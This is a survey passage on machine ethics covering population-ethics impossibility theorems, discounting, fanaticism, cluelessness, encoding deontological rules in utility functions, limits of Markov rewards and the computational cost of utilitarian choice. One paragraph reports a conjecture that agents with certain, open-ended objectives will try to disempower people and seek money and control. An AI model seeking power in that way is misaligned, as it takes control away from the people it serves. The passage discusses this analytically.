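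In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (2011), Arrhenius answers those who accept the conclusion with a theorem that assumes a weaker and more convincing condition in place of the ban on it. The total view has worse implications than that conclusion. It ranks a population of ten billion people in agony at −100 and twenty trillion at 0.2 above one of ten billion at 100, because the first has a total of 3 × 10¹² and the second 10¹².

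Another way out is to deny that a finite number of slight steps leads from any level of welfare to any other, as Arrhenius's main theorems assume. Without this assumption, one can hold that no number of mediocre lives is as good as one excellent life and still satisfy every condition in those theorems. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021) grants that the assumption is dubious, but argues that even without it, no satisfactory ranking of risky options exists.

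### Should a machine have an uncertain objective?

Eckersley concludes that a machine making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise a single complete objective. It could instead use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign probabilities to different rankings.

He also proves how much uncertainty this requires. At least two comparisons in the cycle above must stay open, because transitivity would settle a single open one through the other three. If we instead assign probabilities to complete rankings, each ranking still breaks at least one of the cycle's n links. The links' chances of being broken therefore add up to at least 1, so some condition must have at least a 1/n chance of failing, which is 25% for the four conditions above.

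Eckersley cites John Broome's theory, in which the critical level is vague, as a plausible example of an uncertain objective. Suppose the level might be anything from 0 to 1. The ten trillion people at 0.2 score higher than the ten billion at 100 if the level is below about 0.1, and lower if it is above that. A machine with this objective wouldn't rank the two populations, but it would still reject an option that scores lower than another at every critical level in the range.

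A person who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can reply that a contradiction among four conditions shows only that one of them is false. If the false one is the quality condition, the total view remains, and it ranks every pair of populations. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a machine while people disagree so much. That disagreement is a good reason for caution, but it does not depend on the theorem, and people disagree just as much about moral questions that have no impossibility theorem.

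The theorem still applies when the rules are combined into one score. If a machine adds total welfare to ten billion times average welfare, the two parts are equal for a population of ten billion. Ten billion people with welfare 100 each then score 2 × 10¹², but a hundred trillion people with welfare 0.2 each score about 2 × 10¹³, nearly all of it from the total.

A machine with an uncertain objective also needs a way to act when it has no clear answer. Eckersley suggests that it could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a margin, and otherwise ask a person. A hospital's decision-support system can consult someone more easily than a vehicle about to crash can. He also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will mostly leave them alone. He doesn't prove this, and an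 agent unsure which of two objectives is right may still seek money and control that would serve both.

The rival rules will often agree. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* considers the possibility that, given the facts about climate change, every view of population ethics supports the same policy. If so, the theorems would make no practical difference to climate policy.

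### Endless futures

Suppose one policy produces a welfare of 1 at every time step forever and another produces 2. Both sums are infinite, so adding up welfare doesn't rank them. If the same people live under both policies and each is better off under the second, the Pareto condition ranks the second higher without summing welfare, but it gives no ranking when some people gain and others lose.

The discount factor of a Markov decision process makes the sums finite. With a factor of 0.99, the two streams are worth 100 and 200. But welfare at step 100 counts about 37% as much as welfare now. If each step is a year, one death today outweighs 150 deaths in 500 years. Economists have long disagreed about giving later welfare less weight. Frank Ramsey opposed it in 1928, while the approaches of Tjalling Koopmans (1960) and Peter Diamond (1965) require it.

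One can defend the factor as an allowance for the risk that the world ends. If the world has a 1% chance of ending at each step, even a machine that counts all welfare equally will multiply by 0.99, because that is the probability of reaching the next step. The factor is then a forecast that evidence could refute. With one step a year, it implies a 63% chance that the world ends within a century, which few people would accept.

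An overtaking rule needs no discounting. It ranks one stream above another if, from some step onwards, its running total is always higher. After n steps the two streams above have produced n and 2n, so the second is better. But the rule gives no answer if the lead keeps changing. If one stream runs 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …, and the lead changes at every step. The rule also needs an order in which to count. Generations can be counted in order of time, but people spread across an endless universe have no obvious order, and the ranking may depend on which order we pick.

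*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) extends Harsanyi's theorem to infinite populations by allowing utilities that are not ordinary numbers. Some may be infinitely larger than others, and some pairs may be impossible to rank. If everyone's preferences and the social ranking satisfy independence and suitable Pareto conditions, then a function that generalises addition represents the social ranking. This function matches ordinary addition when only finitely many people have nonzero utility. When infinitely many do, its values for each person's utility don't determine its value for the whole population, so the theorem leaves open much of what a designer would need to know about endless futures.

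In one of their examples, every step has the same infinitesimal probability, and a stream's score is the expected welfare at a step chosen at random. Constant streams of 0.5 and 1 then score 0.5 and 1. A gain to one generation raises the score by only an infinitesimal amount, which violates continuity. A machine with this objective would sacrifice everyone now alive for a gain of 0.01 at every later step. An overtaking rule implies the same choice, because the running total of these gains eventually exceeds any finite loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted gains total about 1.

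### Tiny probabilities

Suppose a machine can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹³. The gamble has an expected value of 10,000 lives, so a machine that maximises expected total welfare takes it and almost certainly saves nobody.

Wilkinson defends this choice. The general principle, which he calls Fanaticism, says that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is a finite benefit large enough that getting it with that probability is better than getting the smaller one for certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, adds the counterpart for harms, that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

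Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard Fanaticism is to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. We must accept that the last ticket is better than the first, refuse some trade no matter how many years it adds, or give up transitivity. The argument does not assume that we should maximise expected utility.

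Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who refuses such long shots. Suppose that saving 1,000 people for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. If some one-in-a-billion chance is nonetheless better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying the number of people saved in each option by 1,000 reverses the ranking, although the two choices have the same structure. If instead every certain benefit, however small, is at least as good as any such chance, there must be two almost equal probabilities such that no benefit at the lower one is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one.

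Wilkinson's most elaborate argument concerns uncertainty about the past. A machine that ranks whole worlds by total welfare should count people who lived in the ancient Indus Valley, though it can't affect them. Wilkinson shows that if its uncertainty about their welfare is wide enough, then for every possible total, the long shot is more likely than the safe option to reach it, so the machine should take the long shot. Yet if the machine would rank the safe option higher given any particular figure for those people's welfare, it can predict that learning the true figure would reverse its choice.

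But the uncertainty has to be enormous. In Wilkinson's construction, a suitable distribution for the choice above leaves a 50% chance that the best guess about past welfare is wrong by more than the equivalent of 10¹² lives. Uncertainty that large is absurd for a Bronze Age civilisation, though less so for all the galaxies together. Such a distribution also has no expected value, so a machine with these beliefs couldn't calculate an expected total.

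A more practical argument for the long shot applies when many machines face the same choice. A billion machines choosing independently would save 10¹² people if they all played safe, and 10¹³ on average if they all took the long shot, with about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. This helps only if the long shots are independent, because if they all depend on the same unlikely fact about the universe, either every machine succeeds or none does.

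### What it costs to accept or refuse

Unlimited stakes cause another problem. The St Petersburg gamble offers a ½ chance of 2 units of utility, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on, so its expected utility is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize it can give. A machine holding a ticket would pay to exchange its winnings for a new ticket, whatever it had won. Beckstead and Thomas prove, without assuming expected utility theory, that anyone who accepts Fanaticism faces gambles of this sort. The defender of Fanaticism is then in much the same position as Wilkinson's opponent, since both can predict that they will change their minds whatever they learn.

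Fanaticism also implies that any chance of an infinite benefit is better than any finite benefit that is certain. Wilkinson accepts this too. In his example, $2,000 could either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives, and he concludes that funding the research is better.

The usual way to refuse is to put an upper limit on utility. If the utility of saving n people is n / (n + 1,000,000), which never reaches 1, then saving 1,000 people for certain has a utility of about 0.001, and the one-in-a-billion chance can never be worth more than a billionth. But the machine's choices then depend on events it can't affect. Suppose it can either save a million people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three million. If nobody else has been saved, the certain rescue has the higher expected utility, 0.5 compared with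 0.375. If someone in another galaxy has already saved 100 million people, and the machine counts them, the gamble has the higher expected utility.

Beckstead and Thomas describe another odd result. If ten billion years of happy life already come close to the limit on utility, a 50% chance of 10⁸⁰ happy years instead of ten billion may not make up for a 50% chance of one extra second of misery.

A designer can reduce these problems by setting the limit high. If we replace the 1,000,000 in the formula with ten billion, the machine still saves the 1,000 people, but it now takes the 50% chance of saving three million in both cases. The strange reversals remain only for stakes in the billions.

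Others would ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. With a threshold of one in a million, this rule fails when a falling satellite is certain to kill one of two million people. Each person's death has a probability of one in two million, so a machine that treats each death as a separate outcome ignores them all.

Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved version, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of an option's range of outcomes, except to break ties. It avoids this mistake, but if a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is just below the threshold, it counts for less than a very slightly higher chance of creating one good life. Any such rule can also go badly wrong when it is applied repeatedly. A delivery drone that ignores a one-in-two-million risk of killing a bystander on each flight will kill about five people in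 ten million flights.

Wilkinson gives reasons to distrust the common inclination to ignore small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. For a machine with narrow tasks, a high cap on utility seems the better compromise, since it keeps small risks in the calculation.

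### Effects nobody can foresee

Even a trivial act may have enormous consequences. In an example from Greaves's *Cluelessness*, someone helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when the two of them arrive everywhere they go afterwards, which delays some people and speeds up others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

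Such effects don't cancel out. If an act has a million later effects, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit, their sum is typically about 800 units from zero, far more than the value of the help. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping has better actual consequences than walking on. The philosopher James Lenman used this problem as an objection to consequentialism in 2000.

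A machine that uses expected consequences can treat the unforeseeable effects of helping the old lady as cancelling out, on the grounds that for every story in which helping leads to the birth of a tyrant, there is an equally likely one in which walking on does. The difference in expected value then depends only on her safe crossing. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If we know only that someone will take a book of a single colour from a shelf, the probability of red is ½ when we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but much lower when we list every colour.

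Greaves still thinks the principle is sound in simple cases like the road crossing. Without it, we couldn't criticise someone who was 90% sure that helping leads to the tyrant but admitted they had no reason to think so.

Greaves finds a more serious problem in complex cases, where the evidence about long-run effects points in different directions. Suppose a health programme will save 1,000 lives this year. It will also affect population growth, and experts can say only that the expected value of this effect is between a loss of 5,000 lives and a gain of 5,000. The expected total is therefore between −4,000 and 6,000, so the machine can't tell whether the programme does more good than harm. Indifference doesn't help, because the evidence for a gain differs from the evidence for a loss. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex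 cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

### A fixed population, a finite horizon and bounded stakes

These problems don't arise if the same people exist whatever the machine does, if it counts only effects up to a fixed date, and if no outcome is enormously better or worse than the others. Many systems don't meet these conditions. Eckersley gives the example of software that allocates doctors' time and money, and so affects patients' fertility as well as their health. Designers can impose a cut-off date even when later effects matter, but the machine will then ignore those effects.

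The robot at the burning building fits the restricted setting well. The same four people count whichever wing it enters, so the total, the average and the critical-level sum rank its options the same way. Its task ends when the fire is out, so the sum is finite without discounting. The robot has no evidence about what the survivors' descendants will do, so by Greaves's argument it can leave them out. It can save at most three people in the west wing, so a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all three is worth three billionths of a life, far less than a certain rescue.

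## Whether rules, rights and prohibitions fit into a utility function

If the rescue robot could save three people only by using a bystander's body to prop up a falling beam, killing the bystander, it would do so if it maximised total welfare. Most moral codes forbid this. A designer who wants the robot to obey such a code could either abandon expected utility or write the prohibition into the utility function.

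Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues for keeping the utility function. His outcomes are whole histories, each a complete record of the machine's actions and observations. Suppose an ethical system ranks any two histories and never ranks them in a circle. If there are finitely many histories, numbering them from worst to best gives a utility function. For an endless list h₁, h₂, h₃, …, each history's utility can be the sum of 1/2ʲ over every hⱼ that ranks below it. A higher-ranked history then gets a larger number than a lower-ranked one, because its sum includes every term in the lower one's sum plus the term for the lower one itself.

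Hibbard suggests scoring each history by the number and severity of the rules the machine breaks. A lie might lower the score by 1 point, a theft by 5 and a killing by 1,000. The machine can then choose even when every option breaks some rule, a case in which a plain list of rules gives no guidance.

### What the translation leaves open

Hibbard offers this as a case for utilitarian ethics, but the total of everyone's welfare is only one of the functions his argument allows, and a function that counts lies and thefts isn't utilitarian. Under many moral codes, it also matters who kills. A robot with an agent-centred constraint may not kill one person even to stop two other robots from killing one person each. Its utility function must give a lower number to the history in which it kills one person than to the history in which the others kill two, and each of the other robots would need a different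 function. A utilitarian ranking is the same for everyone and favours the history with fewer deaths.

Philosophers call this kind of translation consequentialising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a theory that forbids killing an innocent person even to save several others. In translation, any outcome in which the agent has killed an innocent person ranks below any in which the agent has merely let innocent people die. Critics call such translations empty. If one can translate every consistent set of verdicts, having a utility function doesn't distinguish a follower of Kant from a utilitarian. They also object that the function can't explain why killing is wrong, since its wrongness is the reason it gets a low number. An engineer may not mind, because a machine needs correct verdicts more than explanations, but someone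 must know the verdicts before anyone can write the function.

Some moral ideas are hard to fit into a utility function even in this way. Most people think that a firefighter may enter a collapsing building to save a stranger but has no duty to. A maximiser must go in if that has the higher utility, and if staying out has the same utility, going in is no better and so no more admirable.

Ranking histories also settles very little about risk, because expected utility depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. If doing nothing wrong, telling a lie and killing an innocent person have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, telling a lie is as bad as taking a 50% risk of killing someone. If the utilities are 1,000, 999 and 0, it is as bad as taking a 0.1% risk. Both functions give the same ranking, so the designers must still choose between them.

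Some deontologists reject the expected-utility formula itself, because it gives each outcome a number that doesn't depend on how likely the outcome was. Suppose a robot vehicle races past a school and by luck hits nobody. A deontologist may hold that it wronged the children it endangered, which makes this outcome worse than if it had driven safely. Hibbard's histories can partly meet this objection because they include the vehicle's evidence that children were nearby, so the utility function can deduct points for speeding despite that evidence.

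### "Never kill an innocent person"

Suppose a machine gets 1 point for each life it saves and loses 1,000 for each innocent person it kills. It will then kill one person to save 1,001. Many deontologists accept exceptions of this kind, but absolutists don't. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit.

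Replacing the 1,000 with infinity doesn't help. Almost every act has some tiny chance of killing someone, and a billionth of an infinite penalty is still infinite. Careful driving and mass murder would therefore both score minus infinity, and the machine couldn't rank one above the other.

A lexical ranking avoids the tie. It gives each outcome two numbers. The first is −1 if the machine kills an innocent person and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the number of lives saved. The machine chooses the action with the highest expected value of the first number, and uses the expected value of the second only to break ties. But a fire engine that sets out is slightly more likely to run someone over than one that stays in the station. A fire engine with this ranking would therefore stay in the station, however many people were in the fire. The ranking also violates the continuity axiom, as Adam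 Bales noted of absolute prohibitions.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, finds the same difficulty in Anscombe's ban on punishing the innocent. If the ban lets courts convict only when the chance of innocence is zero, they can never convict anyone. If it applies only when the court is certain that the defendant is innocent, it will hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain.

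### Two skiers and a limit on risk

An absolutist may therefore set a limit, such as a 5% risk of killing an innocent person, and let consequences decide only when the risk is below it. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against this in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop each skier only by shooting him dead. The marksman's moral code permits him to kill a would-be murderer but absolutely forbids him to kill someone who endangers others unknowingly.

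Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being unaware of the danger, and therefore innocent, independently of the other. The marksman may then shoot either skier, because 4% is below the limit. But he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. He could reply that the limit applies to each shot separately. But then killing both skiers with one bullet would break the limit while killing them with two would not, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

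Huemer shows that any probability limit between 0 and 1 can violate a principle that seems obvious: if an act is right whether or not one performs a second, and the second is right whether or not one performs the first, then performing both is right. The reverse problem affects people who think great art is worth more than any amount of ordinary benefit. Suppose such a donor has $20,000 and two struggling artists each need $10,000. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the donor's limit. Supporting either artist is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor, yet the chance that at least one of them succeeds is above the limit, so the donor should support both.

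David Enoch and two co-authors replied in 2008 that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than a 4% risk of being killed while innocent. But the rule also permits killing a hundred people who each have a 4% chance of being innocent, even though there is a 98% chance that at least one of them is, yet forbids killing one person who has a 6% chance of being innocent. Two separate 4% risks to the same person also still add up to more than the 5% limit.

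A machine could instead keep a running total of the risks it has taken and stop at 5%. It would then let the second group die because of a risk it took for the first group, or one it took last year, even though another machine with an unused allowance could shoot.

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, proposed a different test, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This explains why the fire engine is allowed to set out, since everyone it endangers also benefits from the fire service. The test gives no clear answer about the skiers, unless shooting people who might be murderers is part of a system that also benefits innocent skiers.

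### An absolute ban with ordinary numbers

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that ordinary expected utility can accommodate absolutism. They put an upper limit on the value of saving lives. If saving any number of people is worth less than 100 and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. A machine may still take an almost 10% risk of killing someone if it would save enough people, so it can send out a fire engine despite a small risk of a fatal accident on the way.

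As with any upper limit on utility, the machine's choice then depends on how many people are already safe. In the skier case, suppose saving n people is worth 100n / (n + 10), so that saving ten is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth 66.7. Each shot has an expected loss of 0.04 × 1,000 = 40. Shooting one skier scores 50 − 40 = 10, and shooting both scores 66.7 − 80 = −13.3, so the machine shoots one skier and lets the other avalanche happen. This doesn't contradict Huemer's principle, because the second shot is no longer right once the first group is safe. But the second ten people count for a third as much as they would have if the first ten had died, which is hard to justify.

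*Absolutism and its Limits* considers the same method for weighing a life against headaches and other minor troubles, and argues against such limits. A finite penalty with no upper limit on the value of lives treats the two groups alike. If each life saved is worth 1 and each innocent death costs 200, either shot scores 10 − 8 = 2 and both together score 4. The absolutist will object that such a machine would kill one innocent person to save 201. But a robot that never faces a choice involving so many lives will never make that exception, and the finite penalty is the better design for it. The designers must still choose the penalty carefully. With a penalty of 1,000, a robot could accept at most a 0.3% risk of killing a bystander to save three people.

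### Rules that a step-by-step reward cannot express

Hibbard's function can score a whole history at once, but a reinforcement learner usually gets a Markov reward, which is given at each step of a Markov decision process and can't depend on earlier steps. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that such rewards can't express some tasks that are easy to describe, such as crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward makes the four policies that do this score higher than all the others.

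Their simplest example needs only two states and two actions, and it can be adapted into a rule of fairness. A hospital robot visits Ann and then Bob, who each ask for an extra blanket. The robot may grant or refuse each request, but it must treat the two patients alike. Granting both requests must therefore score higher than granting only Ann's, so giving Bob a blanket must raise the total reward. But refusing both must also score higher than granting only Bob's, so giving him a blanket must lower the total. No reward function can meet both requirements if the state records only that Bob is asking, and not how the robot answered Ann.

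Adding the answer Ann got to the state solves this problem, because the reward can then be 1 for giving Bob the same answer and 0 for giving him a different one. But each yes-or-no fact the robot must remember can double the number of states.

Designers can find out in advance whether they need to do this. Abel and his co-authors give polynomial-time algorithms that take a fully described environment and a task, and either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. In their tests on random tasks in small environments, a reward was harder to find when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also showed that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

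Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, asked when one reward can replace several. Suppose a machine has one reward for safety and another for lives saved, and a rule that ranks policies by their expected totals on each. They proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to ranking policies by a weighted sum of those totals. They compare this to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, with reward functions in place of people. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce lexical priority, maximin, or rules that maximise one total while keeping another above a limit.

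A utility function can't represent a limit on risk, even if it scores whole histories. Suppose a machine may take at most a 5% risk of killing someone. A safe policy saves 10 people with no such risk, and a dangerous one saves 30 with an 8% risk. If the machine tosses a coin at the start to choose between them, it saves 20 people on average with a 4% risk. It ranks the toss above the dangerous policy, which exceeds the limit, and above the safe policy, which saves fewer people. But the expected utility of the toss can't be higher than that of the better policy, so no utility function can produce this ranking.

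Skalse and Abate's standard is demanding because it requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to rank the best policy first, and that policy is a fixed assignment of actions to states, some Markov reward always works. But a learner in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

They also prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have a total that is a curved, always increasing function of another reward's total over every possible sequence of steps. To apply the upper limit on the value of saving lives, the machine therefore also needs to remember how many people it has already saved.

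Utility functions are also limited in expressing rules about what must remain possible, such as an instruction always to be able to return to the starting point. Some rights have this form. A robot that clears rubble might have a rule always to leave people a way out, whether or not they use it. In a known building, designers could mark by hand every state in which someone is trapped and penalize it, but the same penalties would be wrong in another building.

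For several of these tasks, researchers have built learning algorithms that keep separate rewards instead of combining them into one. Some use two rewards and maximise one only as far as the other allows. Others rank rewards lexically. A designer who wants a firm limit on risk can therefore still use reinforcement learning, but the machine won't be maximising a single expected utility.

### Do the victims care?

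In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld concludes from the difficulty of writing rules for machines that designers should instead give them a consequentialist ethics, and preference utilitarianism in particular. Other moral theories rely on distinctions between direct and indirect consequences, between causing harm and failing to prevent it, and between intending harm and merely foreseeing it. Oesterheld doubts that anyone can define these for every possible machine. For example, nobody thinks bending a finger is wrong in itself, but it is wrong when the finger is on the trigger of a gun pointed at a person. An artificial mind might not divide the chain of events from finger to death as people do. He also suspects that rules such as "do not kill" are popular partly because they are vague, and that people would no longer agree on them if someone defined them exactly.

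He adds that even if the distinctions had exact definitions, machines shouldn't use them. A machine's good intentions don't help the person it injures, so people should judge it by its effects, as they do a thunderstorm. Everyone, including the designers, is a potential victim, so everyone should want the machine that brings about the best consequences.

He also thinks preference utilitarianism can answer the usual horror stories, such as a machine that kills people for their organs. If nobody wants this, as critics say, then a machine that satisfies preferences won't do it. The machine might even follow strict rules if people want it to.

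This answer is weaker than it looks, because somebody usually wants the outcome. If a hospital could save five patients by killing one visitor for their organs, the patients and their families might want it to. The visitor and everyone who fears the same fate would object, and the machine would have to weigh their preferences against those of the patients and families. It would often spare the visitor, because many people would share that fear. But a right is supposed to protect the visitor even when the comparison favours killing them, for instance if the hospital could keep the killing secret.

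Intentions also help to predict what a machine will do next, which the comparison with a thunderstorm overlooks. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagine two self-driving cars, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Each has to hit either a dog or a person, and each hits the dog. The outcome is the same, but the car that likes killing dogs is more likely to kill another, so dog owners have good reason to want it kept out of their neighbourhood.

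### Double effect in a logic program

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also show that a program can apply two of the distinctions Oesterheld thinks nobody can formalise, at least in small cases. The doctrine of double effect governs acts with both good and bad effects. Their formal version permits such an act if it meets four conditions:

- The act is not forbidden in itself.
- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a fixed amount.
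- The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

To check whether a harm is a means to a benefit, the program deletes every statement about the people and things involved in the harm. If the benefit no longer occurs, the harm was a means to it.

They tested this on two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. If that person is deleted from the scenario, diverting the trolley still saves the two, so the death is a side effect and the program permits the act. In the second, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, and the body will stop it. If that person is deleted, nothing stops the trolley, so the program forbids the push. Both acts save two people and kill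 one, and the program took less than three seconds in total on each case.

This is a partial answer to Oesterheld, who asked for definitions that work universally. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their test for means is unreliable when the harm and the benefit involve the same thing. If a drug cures a patient but makes him feel sick, for example, deleting everything about the patient also deletes the cure, so the test seems to classify the nausea as a means of curing him. The program also can't handle uncertainty. It omits a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have faced the choice, because this requires reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances. Checking a plan with many steps may also take far longer than checking a single push.

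The program also needs information about what the agent intends. In the trolley cases, it derived the intention from an obligation to save the two people, which the researchers supplied. They argue that one can't simply infer intentions from a utility function, since a person may value winning a million dollars highly without intending to win it. Hibbard thinks that behaviour reveals all we can know of anyone's intentions, so a function of histories can take them into account. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result about the smoker shows that many different aims fit the same behaviour. If intentions matter, inspectors will need to see inside the machine, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that nobody can verify a system by seeing only its inputs and outputs.

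Double effect might also make an absolute ban workable. An agent may never be sure that an act will harm nobody, but it can perhaps be sure that it doesn't intend harm, so a ban on intended harm wouldn't forbid everything. The driver of a fire engine, for example, doesn't intend to hit anyone. Huemer points out that people may have unconscious intentions, though one could restrict the ban to conscious ones. His stronger objection is that an agent who intends to harm someone may be unsure whether that person is innocent. The marksman is in this position, and double effect doesn't set an acceptable level of risk for him.

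Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, use a related logic to state three requirements for an act: its reasons can be generalised, it maximises utility, and it respects other people's autonomy. From each requirement they derive a factual statement that must be true if the act is right, and the machine checks that statement by observation. High utility can't make up for failing either of the other two requirements.

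### Rules first, calculation second

A designer can have a machine apply rules before it calculates utilities, instead of writing the rules into the utility function. *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Bauer, 2020) describes such a machine, modelled on the philosopher R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism. It ordinarily follows rules chosen because following them tends to maximise happiness. It calculates utilities only if it has enough time and information and the rules don't settle what to do, perhaps because two of them conflict. It can then turn the result into a new rule.

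Gary Comstock and a co-author had proposed the opposite order in 2015, in which a machine calculates first and falls back on rules when time runs out. Bauer's order suits a robot in a fire better, because the robot can act at once in familiar situations and its behaviour is easier to predict.

Brad Hooker, who defends a form of utilitarianism based only on rules, objected to using calculation to settle conflicts between the rules. He thought people would lose confidence in rules that a calculation could override. Bauer replies that a definite way of resolving conflicts might increase people's confidence.

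Whether people should welcome a machine that calculates utility when its rules conflict depends on which conflicts it resolves that way. Suppose its rules are "never kill an innocent person" and "save lives when you can", and a trolley is heading toward two people. The machine can save them only by pushing a third person in front of the trolley. The rules conflict, so the machine calculates that two lives outweigh one and pushes. If it stores the result, it will push the next person in that position without calculating.

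## How much computation the utilitarian choice needs

Bauer's two-level machine calculates utilities only when it has enough time. The time it needs depends on how many plans it has to compare, how hard their outcomes are to predict and how far ahead it must look. The calculation can take too long on any computer, even if the designers have settled every utility in advance.

### From polynomial time to undecidable

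Computer scientists classify a problem by how fast the steps or memory needed to solve it grow with its size in the worst case. They count steps rather than seconds because the time a step takes depends on the hardware. If a search takes 2ⁿ steps for n acts, a computer that is twice as fast can handle only one more act in the same time.

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time when given a short piece of evidence. For example, a hospital may ask whether it can fit 40 operations into one day without a clash. Finding a timetable may take a very long time, but a finished one is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists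 believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, which they write as P ≠ NP.

For some questions, short evidence confirms a "no" instead. If someone asks whether a plan is safe against every combination of breakdowns, one combination that kills a patient proves that it is not. The hardest problems of this type are co-NP-complete, and they too have polynomial-time algorithms only if P = NP.

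PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They are at least as hard as anything in NP or co-NP, and they might remain intractable even if P = NP. Alan Turing found the best-known undecidable problem in 1936, when he proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

### Single acts, pairs and sequences

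Stenseke starts with a machine that can query an oracle for the welfare any plan would produce, so it doesn't have to predict anything. The machine needs n queries to find the best of n acts, and n(n + 1)/2 to find the best plan of at most two acts, which is 55 for ten acts. If the order of the acts matters, as it does when a robot can turn off the gas before or after it breaks down a door, it needs n² queries, or 100 for ten acts. All three counts are polynomial in n.

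If n acts are available and a plan can contain any number of them, each used at most once, there are 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of acts to consider. If order matters, the number of plans grows faster, roughly in proportion to the factorial n! = 1 × 2 × … × n.

| Acts available | Sets of acts | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

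A computer that evaluates a billion options a second can check every subset of 20 acts in about a millisecond, but would take about 210 years to check every ordered plan made from them.

Adding up people's utilities accounts for little of the computation. If the oracle has reported each person's welfare separately, comparing ten acts for a million people takes about ten million additions, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Considering every combination of acts takes much more computation.

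Whether the problem is tractable also depends on how the machine receives the values. If it can look up only one plan's value at a time and the values follow no pattern, it has to check every plan, because any plan it skips might be the best. This would be true even if P = NP. If it receives a full table of values, it can find the best plan in one pass. The problem then counts as tractable, but only because tractability is measured relative to the size of the input, and the table has 2ⁿ − 1 entries. If the values come from a short formula, the difficulty depends on the formula. When each act adds a fixed amount regardless of the machine's other acts, the machine needs only n steps to pick the acts that add a positive amount. For some other short formulas, finding the best plan is NP-hard.

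### Predicting what an act will cause

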